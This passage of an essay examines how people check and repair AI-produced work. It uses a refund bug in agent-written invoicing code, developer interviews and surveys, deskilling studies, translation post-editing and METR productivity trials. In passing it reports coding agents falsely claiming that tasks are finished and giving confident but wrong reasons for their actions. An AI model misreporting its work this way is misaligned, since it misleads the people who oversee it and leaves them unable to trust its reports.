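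However, the person who saves the effort is often not the one harmed by the error. If a recruiter skips the rejected applications, she saves an afternoon, but an applicant who was wrongly rejected loses a job. A choice that is sensible for the reviewer may therefore do more harm than good overall. Wolfe points out that the berry rule also fails in a clinic, because a patient doesn't benefit when her radiologist moves on to a more promising scan.

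Some lapses in attention are unintentional. One interviewee said that when very busy, they might not notice that they had stopped paying attention. For *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. People's minds tended to wander more when targets were rare, and they missed more targets when their minds wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for much of the increase in misses when targets were rare, although Dewis and colleagues believe that rarity also has some effect of its own.

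When no target was present, people whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to answer. They were less accurate and saved no time. Similarly, a reviewer who plans her weekend while looking at a page still spends the same 15 minutes on it.

Trying harder helps only to some extent. Kunar and colleagues had people without medical training search mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer. Some participants received false feedback that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, when most people missed 20%. They missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a cancer without getting better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Similarly, a manager who scolds her staff for missing errors may lead them to change sentences that were right. In another of the experiments, people who read beforehand why the search mattered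 medically missed fewer cancers than people who did not.

To decide how carefully to check, a reviewer also needs to know how often the AI is wrong, and she will underestimate this if she counts only the errors she catches. If the better system makes 20 errors in 1,000 reports and she catches eight, it will seem to her that only 0.8% of the reports are faulty, when the true figure is 2%. She may reasonably relax a little, catch five errors in the next thousand, and conclude that the system has improved. To find out how many she misses, she needs to be tested on errors that somebody else has already counted. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* studies searches that include known targets, and an employer can similarly plant errors in the work.

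## Understanding and repairing work one did not do: the case of coding

Researchers can measure detection by planting errors, but they learn little about repair this way, because whoever planted an error can simply remove it. With a real error, the reviewer has to find the cause and everything that depends on it, then choose between patching the work and starting again. The Oregon lawyers deleted the invented cases but left the statements of law that relied on them, so they had detected their error without repairing it. Some of the programmers in the experiment with silent defects also detected errors without repairing them.

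Code is a good case for studying repair because a reviewer can trace exactly how the parts of a program depend on one another, and because programmers have argued for decades about what it takes to change a program someone else wrote.

### A refund that counts as a charge

Suppose a shop lets regular customers pay by monthly invoice, and an AI agent wrote the program that produces the invoices. One function, a small named piece of the program, adds up what each customer owes. The agent also wrote a test for it, in which a customer who buys items for £40, £25 and £10 should owe £75. The function returns 75, so the test passes.

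In March a customer buys a jacket for £120, returns it, and buys a shirt for £30. She should owe £120 − £120 + £30 = £30. Her invoice comes to £270, and she complains.

The reviewer did not write the program, so she starts from the size of the error. The invoice is £240 too high, twice the price of a refunded jacket. Either the program added the refund instead of subtracting it, or it ignored the refund and charged for the jacket twice. She looks up the customer's records and finds one purchase and one refund, so the program must have added the refund.

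She opens the function and sees that it adds up every amount in the records. This would be correct if the records listed refunds as negative numbers, but they list this one as 120 with the word "refund" beside it. She then looks at the code that reads the payments file from the till. The refund is −120 in the file, but the agent's code removes the minus sign before storing the amount.

Now that she knows the cause, she can either make the invoice function subtract refunds or make the program keep the minus sign when it reads the file. Either repair alone brings the invoice to £30. If she makes both, the function subtracts a negative number, 120 − (−120) + 30 = 270, and the customer gets the same wrong invoice as before.

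To choose, she has to find out what else uses the amounts.

| Part of the program | As the agent wrote it | If she changes only the invoice function | If she keeps the minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's invoice | £270 instead of £30 | Right | Right |
| Monthly sales total | £240 too high | Still wrong | Right |
| Discount for customers who spend over £200 | Customer gets it by mistake | Still wrong | Right |
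| Alert to the manager about any refund over £100 | Right | Right | No alert, because −120 is less than 100 |

Changing the invoice function is the obvious patch, because the complaint was about an invoice. It would satisfy the customer but leave two errors that nobody has complained about. Keeping the minus sign corrects all three errors but disables the alert, unless she also changes the alert. The tests won't help her notice this, because the agent tested the alert with a made-up refund of plus 120, which never passes through the code that reads the file. Every test passes before the repair, after either repair, and after both.

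She also has to deal with the invoices the shop has already sent, the discounts it has given, and any report that uses the sales total, because correcting the program changes none of them.

### What a program's author knows

If the reviewer had written the program herself, she would have had to decide whether refunds carry a minus sign, and she would probably remember. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this kind of knowledge is the real product of programming, and that the program's text and documentation are secondary. He called it the programmer's "theory" of how the program handles some part of the world. For the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, from whom Naur took the word, someone has a theory if she can do a thing and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

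According to Naur, the program's author knows at least three things that the documents do not fully contain. She can explain what each part corresponds to in the world, such as a jacket coming back to the shop. She can explain why each part is the way it is, such as why the code removes the minus sign. And she can see how to fit a new demand into the existing program.

His main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a compiler that worked well, and another group wanted to extend it. The new group had the annotated program, a long written discussion of its design, and personal advice from the original group. In several major cases, the new group still proposed additions that ignored existing facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The original group saw instantly that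 these additions would destroy the compiler's power and simplicity, and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original group's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

The new group made these mistakes even though it was motivated and had everything in writing. Naur's explanation was that to fit in a change, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles something the program already does, and that nobody can reduce this kind of resemblance to rules.

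Naur's evidence is thin for a general claim, because it comes from his own experience and that of people he knew. His other main case was a monitoring system of about 200,000 lines, and the programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years. He limited his conclusion to "certain kinds of large programs". A reviewer can probably work out the whole theory of a thirty-line function by reading it.

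Even so, Naur's account explains how a patch that works can do harm. Programmers can usually produce a given behaviour in many ways, all correct, but only some fit the theory. If the reviewer in the shop makes the invoice function subtract refunds, her invoices will be right. But everyone who later adds a calculation to the program will have to remember to check which amounts are refunds.

### When no person ever had the theory

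Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory. Barn and Clark summarise his view as being that documentation alone is not enough to do this, and that a team should attempt a revival only in exceptional circumstances.

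On this account, an AI-written program that no person has studied is already dead when it is delivered. It may still work for a while, as the shop's program did, sending invoices on time until a customer returned a jacket.

Researchers who apply Naur to AI disagree about where the theory should now be kept. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) reads him as implying that a model cannot learn the theory, so the programmer has to build it and keep it in mind. The paper nevertheless holds that well-written prose can convey a theory, and it presents a programming language designed around such prose. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) rejects Naur's claim more directly. Agents remember nothing between sessions, so the theory has to be stored outside them, and the paper argues that most of it should be in the code, where people can run and verify it.

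Code can express part of a theory. If the shop's program had a rule that rejected any refund without a minus sign, the reviewer would have learned the convention from it, and the agent could not have broken the convention unnoticed. But someone would have had to think of the rule, and code that only removes a minus sign does not explain why.

An agent might also have a theory of the program. Ryle's test concerns what someone can do and explain, so an agent that answers questions about the program correctly and fits changes into it well has at least part of one. Agents can often do this by rereading the code, and they may be better readers than the group that extended the compiler. But like that group, an agent in a new session has the code and no memory of writing it. If the reviewer asks why the code removes the minus sign, the agent can only suggest a likely reason. One developer interviewed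 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) estimated that agents are wrong about why they did something 10% of the time, and said that they sound confident anyway.

Another developer in the study described a problem that Naur did not consider. An agent may make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later, and decide differently in another part. The shop's program has this fault. The invoice function is right only if refunds are negative, and the alert is right only if they are positive. A person reading a colleague's program can usually assume that one idea guided it and try to recover that idea. Here there may never have been one, so the reviewer has to choose a convention herself and make every part follow it.

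People can avoid some of this by settling such matters before the agent starts. Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed drafted plans with their agents, split work into small pieces, or wrote the crucial lines themselves. Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* and found that they were writing down knowledge they had kept in their heads, to give the AI context and standards. A developer who has told the agent that refunds carry a minus sign already has the part of the theory she needs when an invoice goes wrong.

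### Patching or starting again

Naur thought people expected changes to a program to be cheap because text is easy to edit. He compared programs with buildings, which often cost less to demolish and rebuild than to alter. For most of software's history, rebuilding a program was also expensive, but AI has changed that. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had Claude Code build a coding agent from a 926-word specification. The new agent then built another working agent from the same specification.

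One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if people could guarantee good tests, they could stop looking at the code and let the AI regenerate all of it whenever the requirements changed. Another already stops an agent when it goes wrong mid-task, rewrites the instructions and starts again, because an agent doesn't get back on track after a correction.

Starting again spares the reviewer from reading the old code, but she still has to know what the program should have done. If she gives the agent the same request to add up each customer's payments, the new program may mishandle refunds too. It may also get something wrong that the old program got right, so she will have to review everything again. Monperrus's short specification probably worked partly because coding agents are a familiar kind of program, while a shop's rules about returns may be known only to its owner.

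Starting again makes most sense when the program is small, the reviewer can state exactly what it should do, and little else depends on it. Developers in the interviews gave agents the most freedom with prototypes, which meet these conditions. Patching makes more sense when the program has been in use for years, because other people and programs will have come to rely on its behavior, including behavior that nobody documented.

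### Four shortcuts in reviewing an agent's code

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the 17 used agents every day. The interviews revealed four shortcuts in reviewing finished code, all of which would have let the refund error through.

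Some developers took the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One said he looked at the plan and the end result and didn't care what happened in between. In the shop, the agent might have planned to read the payments, add up each customer's amounts and print the invoices, and that plan would have been sound.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One always told the agent to run the tests and show the results, since those were easier to read than the code. Several added that this works only if the tests are good. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests are no longer independent evidence when an AI writes them along with the code, and the user must also check whether they capture what was intended. An agent that overlooked refunds when it wrote the invoice function is likely to overlook them again when it writes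 the test.

Many developers skimmed the names of functions or the agent's summary of its changes, and one asked the agent for a diagram of how data moved through the program. A function that adds up amounts to produce an invoice looks right at a glance.

Finally, developers trusted the agent when the work was beyond their own knowledge. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". Another gave the same instructions to two agents and felt more confident when their results matched. But if the instructions don't mention refunds, for example, both agents can easily produce the same wrong invoice.

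The interviews also explain why people take these shortcuts. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent a long time understanding the code because an agent, rather than the developer, had written it. Repairs require more reading, because an agent asked to fix one problem may change other places too, so the developer has to review the whole result after each fix.

One developer still read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues relied on him in meetings to know exactly how the code behaved. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the other developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They did not count errors, so the study can't show how often each shortcut fails. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to review than a large program.

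### What 203 developers reported

A more recent survey suggests that these difficulties are common. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of those who answered, 55% found it difficult to review large or multi-file changes, and 51% to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 2% said reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

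Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. So the time it takes to repair code can also make reviewers less likely to find errors. A reviewer with no time to rewrite a program gains little from discovering that she doesn't understand it, and may prefer not to look too closely.

The survey does not entirely match the interviews. Only 38% of respondents said they relied on automated tests to review an agent's code, while 63% compared the output with the requirements and 56% inspected the diff, which shows the lines that changed. People may review more thoroughly than the interviews suggest, or respondents may have overstated how thoroughly they review.

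These percentages describe only the respondents, because Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform rather than drawing a random sample. They discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise doubtful. Everyone in the sample currently used agents, so people who had given up on them are missing. Of the respondents, 83% reported that agents reduced their workload, although developers can misjudge how much time AI saves them.

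Records of what developers do are hard to interpret. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests, which are proposals to change a shared program, on the public site GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. By this measure, developers have become much more careful.

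On the other hand, 40.1% of the agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of the human-written changes had no independent reviewer. The developer's examination counts as review if she is seen as the code's first reader, but not if she is seen as its author. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone could reverse their conclusion about whether agents' code gets more independent review than people's. Having the same developer start the agent and approve its work also affects repair, because she may be the only person who knows anything about the change, and she knows it only from reading it, whereas a change written by one person and reviewed by another is familiar to both.

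### Learning to repair without repairing

Reviewers may also lose the skills they need for repair, or never acquire them, if AI does the work people used to learn from. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a Python package, new to them, for running several operations at once. All used Python regularly, and more than half had at least seven years of programming experience. One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to retrieve records and handle missing ones.

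Participants had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as possible. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors, read code and understand the concepts behind Trio. The quiz left out code writing because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors.

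According to Anthropic's summary, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. This difference was probably not due to chance (p = 0.01), and it was largest on the questions about finding and diagnosing errors. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

The group without AI seems to have learned about errors by making them. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that these developers ran into significantly more errors specific to Trio. They had to resolve these errors alone, which gave them practice in repair. Participants with an assistant that produced working code met fewer errors and so had less practice.

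How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three, people asked the assistant for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people left more of the thinking to the assistant, and averages ranged from 24% to 39%. People who had the AI generate code and then worked to understand it had the highest average. But each pattern covers only a handful of people, and they chose how to work, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway.

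The experiment measured what people learned in about half an hour and tested them straight afterwards, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have, or that the gap would last once people had used Trio for a month. The instruction to hurry may also have discouraged learning. The effect could be larger with a modern agent, which leaves a person even less to do than this chat assistant did, but the experiment did not test that.

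The best-known field study of the loss of existing skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system, and looked only at examinations done without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months afterwards.

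The review criticises this as a simple before-and-after comparison. Nobody randomised the doctors or patients, so the drop could be due to a different mix of patients, the season or a trend already under way.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and other factors.

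Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would help little in an office where people use AI every day and only occasionally have to work without it. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out modest effects, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. It counted polyps by size, not adenomas confirmed in a laboratory.

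Both studies are about finding something rather than repairing it, so they apply only indirectly to programmers. Learning studies outside medicine have results consistent with the Trio experiment. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help available, then without it again. Their skill grew less when the help had replaced their own reasoning.

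A manager can't easily tell which of her staff still have the skill. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. Yao notes that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work while only one of them has learned from it. The difference appears when they have to work without AI, or when the work breaks. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

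### Why code is still the easiest case

Code is probably the easiest office product to check. The reviewer in the shop can try her repair on a refund immediately and keep that refund as a test, so that nobody can reintroduce the error unnoticed. She can also compare two versions line by line and, if her repair makes things worse, restore the old one in seconds. Someone who corrects a false premise in a strategy paper can't run the paper to see which conclusions change.

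AI can also do much of the repair. Once the reviewer knows that the program mishandles refunds, she can ask an agent to list every place that uses the amounts, explain what each one assumes, and write tests that include refunds. An agent can search a large program much faster than she can. Wang and colleagues report high success rates on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real faults in existing software.

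That success depends partly on the tests. The benchmark scores a fix with tests that the software's own developers wrote independently of the agent, while the shop has only the tests its agent wrote. Wang and colleagues also found that agents' fixes were consistently longer than the reference solutions, which gives the reviewer more to read. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 65% had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. These are impressions, but they date from late summer 2026 and so concern recent agents.

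Restoring an old version brings back the code, but it doesn't recover a file the agent deleted outside the project or undo an invoice that a customer has already paid. Only 20% of the developers in the survey logged or audited their agents' actions, so many would find it hard to work out what else to undo.

An agent's help is also limited by what it can learn from the program. If a customer buys a jacket in March and returns it in April, the shop can subtract the refund from April's sales or correct the total for March. An agent can find every affected line and implement either rule within minutes. But if the owner never chose a rule, the agent cannot find one in the code, and the reviewer has to notice that a choice is needed and ask the owner.

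## Whether checking and repairing is harder than doing the work

The woman who repaired the shop's invoices may have wondered whether writing the program herself would have been easier. "Harder" can mean that checking and repairing takes longer than doing the work directly, is more tiring per minute, or is less likely to end in correct work.

Speed, effort and accuracy don't always improve together. A person using AI can finish a report an hour sooner but leave more errors in it, or take longer and feel less tired at the end. When two colleagues disagree about whether AI has made their work easier, one may be thinking of the effort and the other of the complaints that followed.

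### The argument against checking

There is a general argument that reviewing AI work can't save much:

1. Doing a task gives a person knowledge that she needs to check the result.
2. An AI system's output does not carry this knowledge.
3. A reviewer therefore has to rebuild the knowledge or check without it.
4. Rebuilding it takes nearly as long as doing the task.

If all this is true, a thorough review saves little time and a quick one is unreliable.

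Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, apply this dilemma to police use of AI. Forces are considering language models for jobs such as summarising witness statements and sorting incoming reports, and official guidance usually relies on a person to approve the output. Relins and Birks accept that this can work with a narrow tool, such as one that scores how well two photographs of a face match. The officer only has to decide whether the match makes sense given everything else he knows, without checking the calculation. But a language model that writes an analysis is doing the officer's own job. To find an error, they argue, he must either already know the correct analysis, in which case he didn't need the AI's version, or work it out himself, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. They conclude that human review is an incoherent safeguard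 for such tasks, and they want the police to pause the use of these models until there is better evidence.

The preprint doesn't measure how long reviews take, and both sides of the dilemma are too strong. An officer who knows what happened at an incident may still save half an hour if he doesn't have to write it up. A reviewer can also find some errors without knowing the right answer. A summary that puts a suspect in Leeds and Hull at the same moment contains an error, wherever the suspect was. The dilemma is most convincing when the work is valuable mainly for its judgement, such as deciding which six of forty witness statements matter, because a reader can't tell from the summary alone whether it includes the right six.

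### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some answers take much longer to find than to check. Suppose a customer pays £8,412 without saying which of her 60 open invoices she is paying. A bookkeeper could spend an hour looking for a combination that fits. If an AI system proposes seven invoices, he can add them up in a minute. He can check a telephone number by looking it up, or test a program by running it, just as quickly, without knowing how the system arrived at either.

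But a quick check, such as adding up the invoices or looking up a court case, tests only one property of the answer. There are about 386 million ways to choose seven invoices out of 60, so many wrong combinations could also add up to £8,412. A matching total doesn't show that the customer meant to pay those invoices.

How hard an answer is to check can also depend on the answer itself. Suppose a manager asks whether any of her firm's 300 supply contracts lets the supplier raise prices without notice. If the AI system points to clause 14 of one contract, she can read the clause in a minute. If it answers that none of them does, she has to read all 300 to be sure.

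Checking for omissions, confirming negative answers, and working out what somebody meant all require the knowledge that comes from doing the work, but some other checks don't.

### Editors, auditors and senior lawyers

A senior lawyer reviewing a trainee's memo doesn't reread every case the trainee read. She lacks most of the trainee's knowledge of those cases but still catches many errors, because she knows the law and where such memos usually go wrong. This suggests that a reviewer can do a good job without rebuilding the author's knowledge.

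The lawyer's general knowledge is just as useful when an AI system wrote the memo, but she loses other things she relied on when a trainee wrote it. She can ask a trainee why the memo leaves out a certain case, and the trainee will remember. The trainee has probably already checked the memo, since her career depends on it. The trainee also learns from the corrections, so an hour spent on one memo saves time on the next. After a few months, the lawyer knows that this trainee is careful with facts but careless with dates. Someone who uses the same AI system for the same kind of memo every day can also learn what it usually gets right and wrong, but may have to start again when the company releases a new version.

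Auditors check accounts in a way that depends less on who prepared them. They compare the accounts with bank statements and letters from customers, and they count the stock. This works equally well on accounts that an AI system prepared. It is slow, though, and is practical partly because auditors examine only a sample.

Human review is not a very high standard either, since individuals find only about half of the errors in their colleagues' spreadsheets. The volume of work to check may matter more than who or what produced it. In *HAIF*, a proposed set of working rules for teams that use AI, Bara (2026) points out that organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, but that checking its output takes those same people's skills. Bara offers no data, but a senior lawyer who used to receive three memos a day from trainees, for example, could now receive thirty.

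### Checking a sample

Sampling can save a reviewer from redoing most of the work. Suppose an AI system sorts 1,000 expense claims into categories, and checking each one takes a minute. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours. An accountant instead spends an hour checking 60 at random and finds no mistakes. If 5% of the claims were in the wrong category, she would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%.

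Up to 50 claims could still be in the wrong category, and she hasn't repaired any of them. That is acceptable for taxi receipts, but not for doses of medicine. Sampling also needs many similar items, so she can't use it to check whether one particular memo is sound, and a good result on expense claims is little evidence of how well the system summarises contracts. Relins and Birks emphasise this last difficulty, because people can set a language model a new kind of task just by typing a new request.

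### Counting the minutes

Whether AI saves time on a given task depends on four quantities:

average time = request + checking + (chance of repair × repair time)

Suppose a worker needs 60 minutes to do a task herself. If an AI draft is easy to check, she might spend 5 minutes writing the request, 20 checking the draft, and 50 repairing it in the 30% of cases where she finds something wrong. The average is 5 + 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 40 minutes. If the draft is hard to check, she might spend 35 minutes checking it and 60 repairing it in the half of cases where she finds something wrong. The average is then 5 + 35 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 minutes, which is 10 minutes longer than doing the task herself.

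The calculation leaves out the errors she misses. The last column of the table adds invented figures for these.

| | Request | Checking | Average repair | Total minutes | Tasks in 100 that still contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work | | | | 60 | 5 |
| Draft that is easy to check | 5 | 20 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
| The same draft, skimmed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Draft that is hard to check | 5 | 35 | 30 | 70 | 10 |

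The easy draft has an error in 40 cases out of 100. A careful reviewer finds 30 of these errors, and a reviewer who skims finds only 10. The reviewer who skims takes less time because she reads less and finds fewer errors to repair. If a firm measures only how long reviewers take, its most careless reviewer will look the most productive.

The carefully checked draft saves 20 minutes per task compared with direct work, but leaves five more errors in every 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks, that is 2,000 minutes saved, or 400 minutes (about 6.7 hours) for each extra error. The draft is therefore worth using only if an error takes less time than that to fix later.

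The worker can also limit the time she loses on a bad draft by discarding it and starting again. If she discards every draft in which she finds an error, easy drafts still save time overall as long as she discards fewer than 58 in 100. Hard drafts save time only if she discards fewer than 33 in 100, because she has already spent 40 minutes on each one when she decides whether to keep it.

### What translators have found

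Translators have compared repairing work with doing it from scratch for longer than any other profession. They call correcting a machine's translation "post-editing." Researchers usually measure the time it takes, the number of keystrokes, and the mental effort, which they often infer from pauses.

*The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) compared post-editing machine translations with translating from scratch in a controlled experiment on translation from English into Arabic, French and German. Post-editing took less time and produced better translations. Machine translation was much worse then than it is now, so repair can be worthwhile even when the draft is poor.

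Toral, Wieling and Way (2018), in *Post-editing Effort of a Novel With Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, had six professional translators work on parts of a fantasy novel. When correcting output from the better of two machine systems, they worked 36% faster than when translating from scratch, so an hour's work would take about 44 minutes. They also used 23% fewer keystrokes. They paused 42% less often, but their pauses were 25% longer. Multiplying these averages suggests that they spent about 27% less time pausing, which is close to the saving in working time. By this rough measure, post-editing was no more tiring per minute than translating.

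Commercial work varies more. In *Is Post-Editing Really Faster Than Human Translation?*, Terribile (2024) analysed 90 million words translated by 879 linguists and found that post-editing was usually, but not always, faster. The amount of text a linguist changed did not reliably predict how long the work took, which makes sense because a translator can spend several minutes deciding that a sentence needs no change.

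Quality is harder to summarise. Toral (2019) found in *Post-editese* that post-edited machine translations had a less varied vocabulary than translations from scratch and followed the source language more closely. Each sentence may be correct, but the translator has kept some of the machine's choices she wouldn't have made herself.

All these systems are older than today's language models, which translate better and so probably need less repair. But translation is also unusually easy to review, because the reviewer can compare the output with the source sentence by sentence and see at once if a paragraph is missing. Someone reviewing a two-page summary of 200 complaints can't compare it with the source that way.

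### METR's trials with programmers

The best-known result against AI assistance comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers do 246 real tasks on large public projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

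Besides spending about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output, the programmers spent 4% waiting for it and also had to write the requests. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, including roughly 11 minutes of checking and cleaning up and 5 of waiting. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so more than half of the attempts produced nothing they could use directly.

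The slowdown seemed greater on tasks the programmers knew well. The researchers warn against relying on any single explanation of this kind, but it fits the time account. Someone who has worked on a program for five years can check a change to it better than anyone else, but she can also write the change quickly, so she has the least to gain from a draft. This supports a weaker version of Relins and Birks's dilemma, in which the people best able to check AI work are often the ones who need it least.

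Some of the programmers said that working with AI took less effort, so the work may have been slower but less tiring. That might help explain why they thought they had been faster.

Even then, the result did not hold for all programming. In a summer 2024 experiment, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The 2025 trial is also dated now, since its participants mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

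METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), so AI may have made no difference for either group.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call these data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore lacked the tasks on which AI helps most, and the true saving is probably larger than the estimates. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an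 hour, which made it easier to refuse. Some participants ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

The refusals are evidence about effort. One programmer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Most people would rather ride than walk even when traffic is bad, so the comparison is better evidence of how tiring the work is than of how long it takes.

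People's own estimates are much higher than the trial's. In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for low-value jobs that would otherwise take too long. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that her project hardly needs and that she would never have built by hand. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how far the programmers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed.

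Newer models seem to help more than older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how either group compares with people doing the work themselves. A reviewer can also check the main result of this task just by timing the program.

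### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He would measure productivity by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted into the company's programs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

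The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. Some of that rise may have had other causes, and the researchers' preferred estimate of the increase associated with AI use is about 1.5-fold. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. They also worked only slightly more days. The gain was large in newer programs and small and uncertain in old ones, which is consistent with METR's first trial, where the programs were ten years old on average.

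The company could not check all this work as it had before. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

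These percentages apply to a much larger number of pull requests. If 21% of the new total received a written comment, people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month. But the number that went through without any written human comment was roughly four times as high.

This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers undid about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues call these measures rough because they miss security holes, breakdowns and code that will be hard to change in three years. Reviewers may also have skipped the changes that least needed review.

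When people did review AI-written changes, the time from the first human review to the final merge was about 20% longer than for the same developer's other changes of similar size. The AI-written changes also drew about 9% more comments, but did not go through more rounds of correction. The developers chose which work to do with AI, so other differences between the two kinds of change may explain part of the extra time and comments.

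The study is good evidence that a company can produce much more code with AI under favourable conditions, which here included no limit on spending. It doesn't show that people can produce and check code twice as fast, because the company did less human checking per change. Open-source projects may also be giving up some human checking to produce more code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

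### From code to finished software

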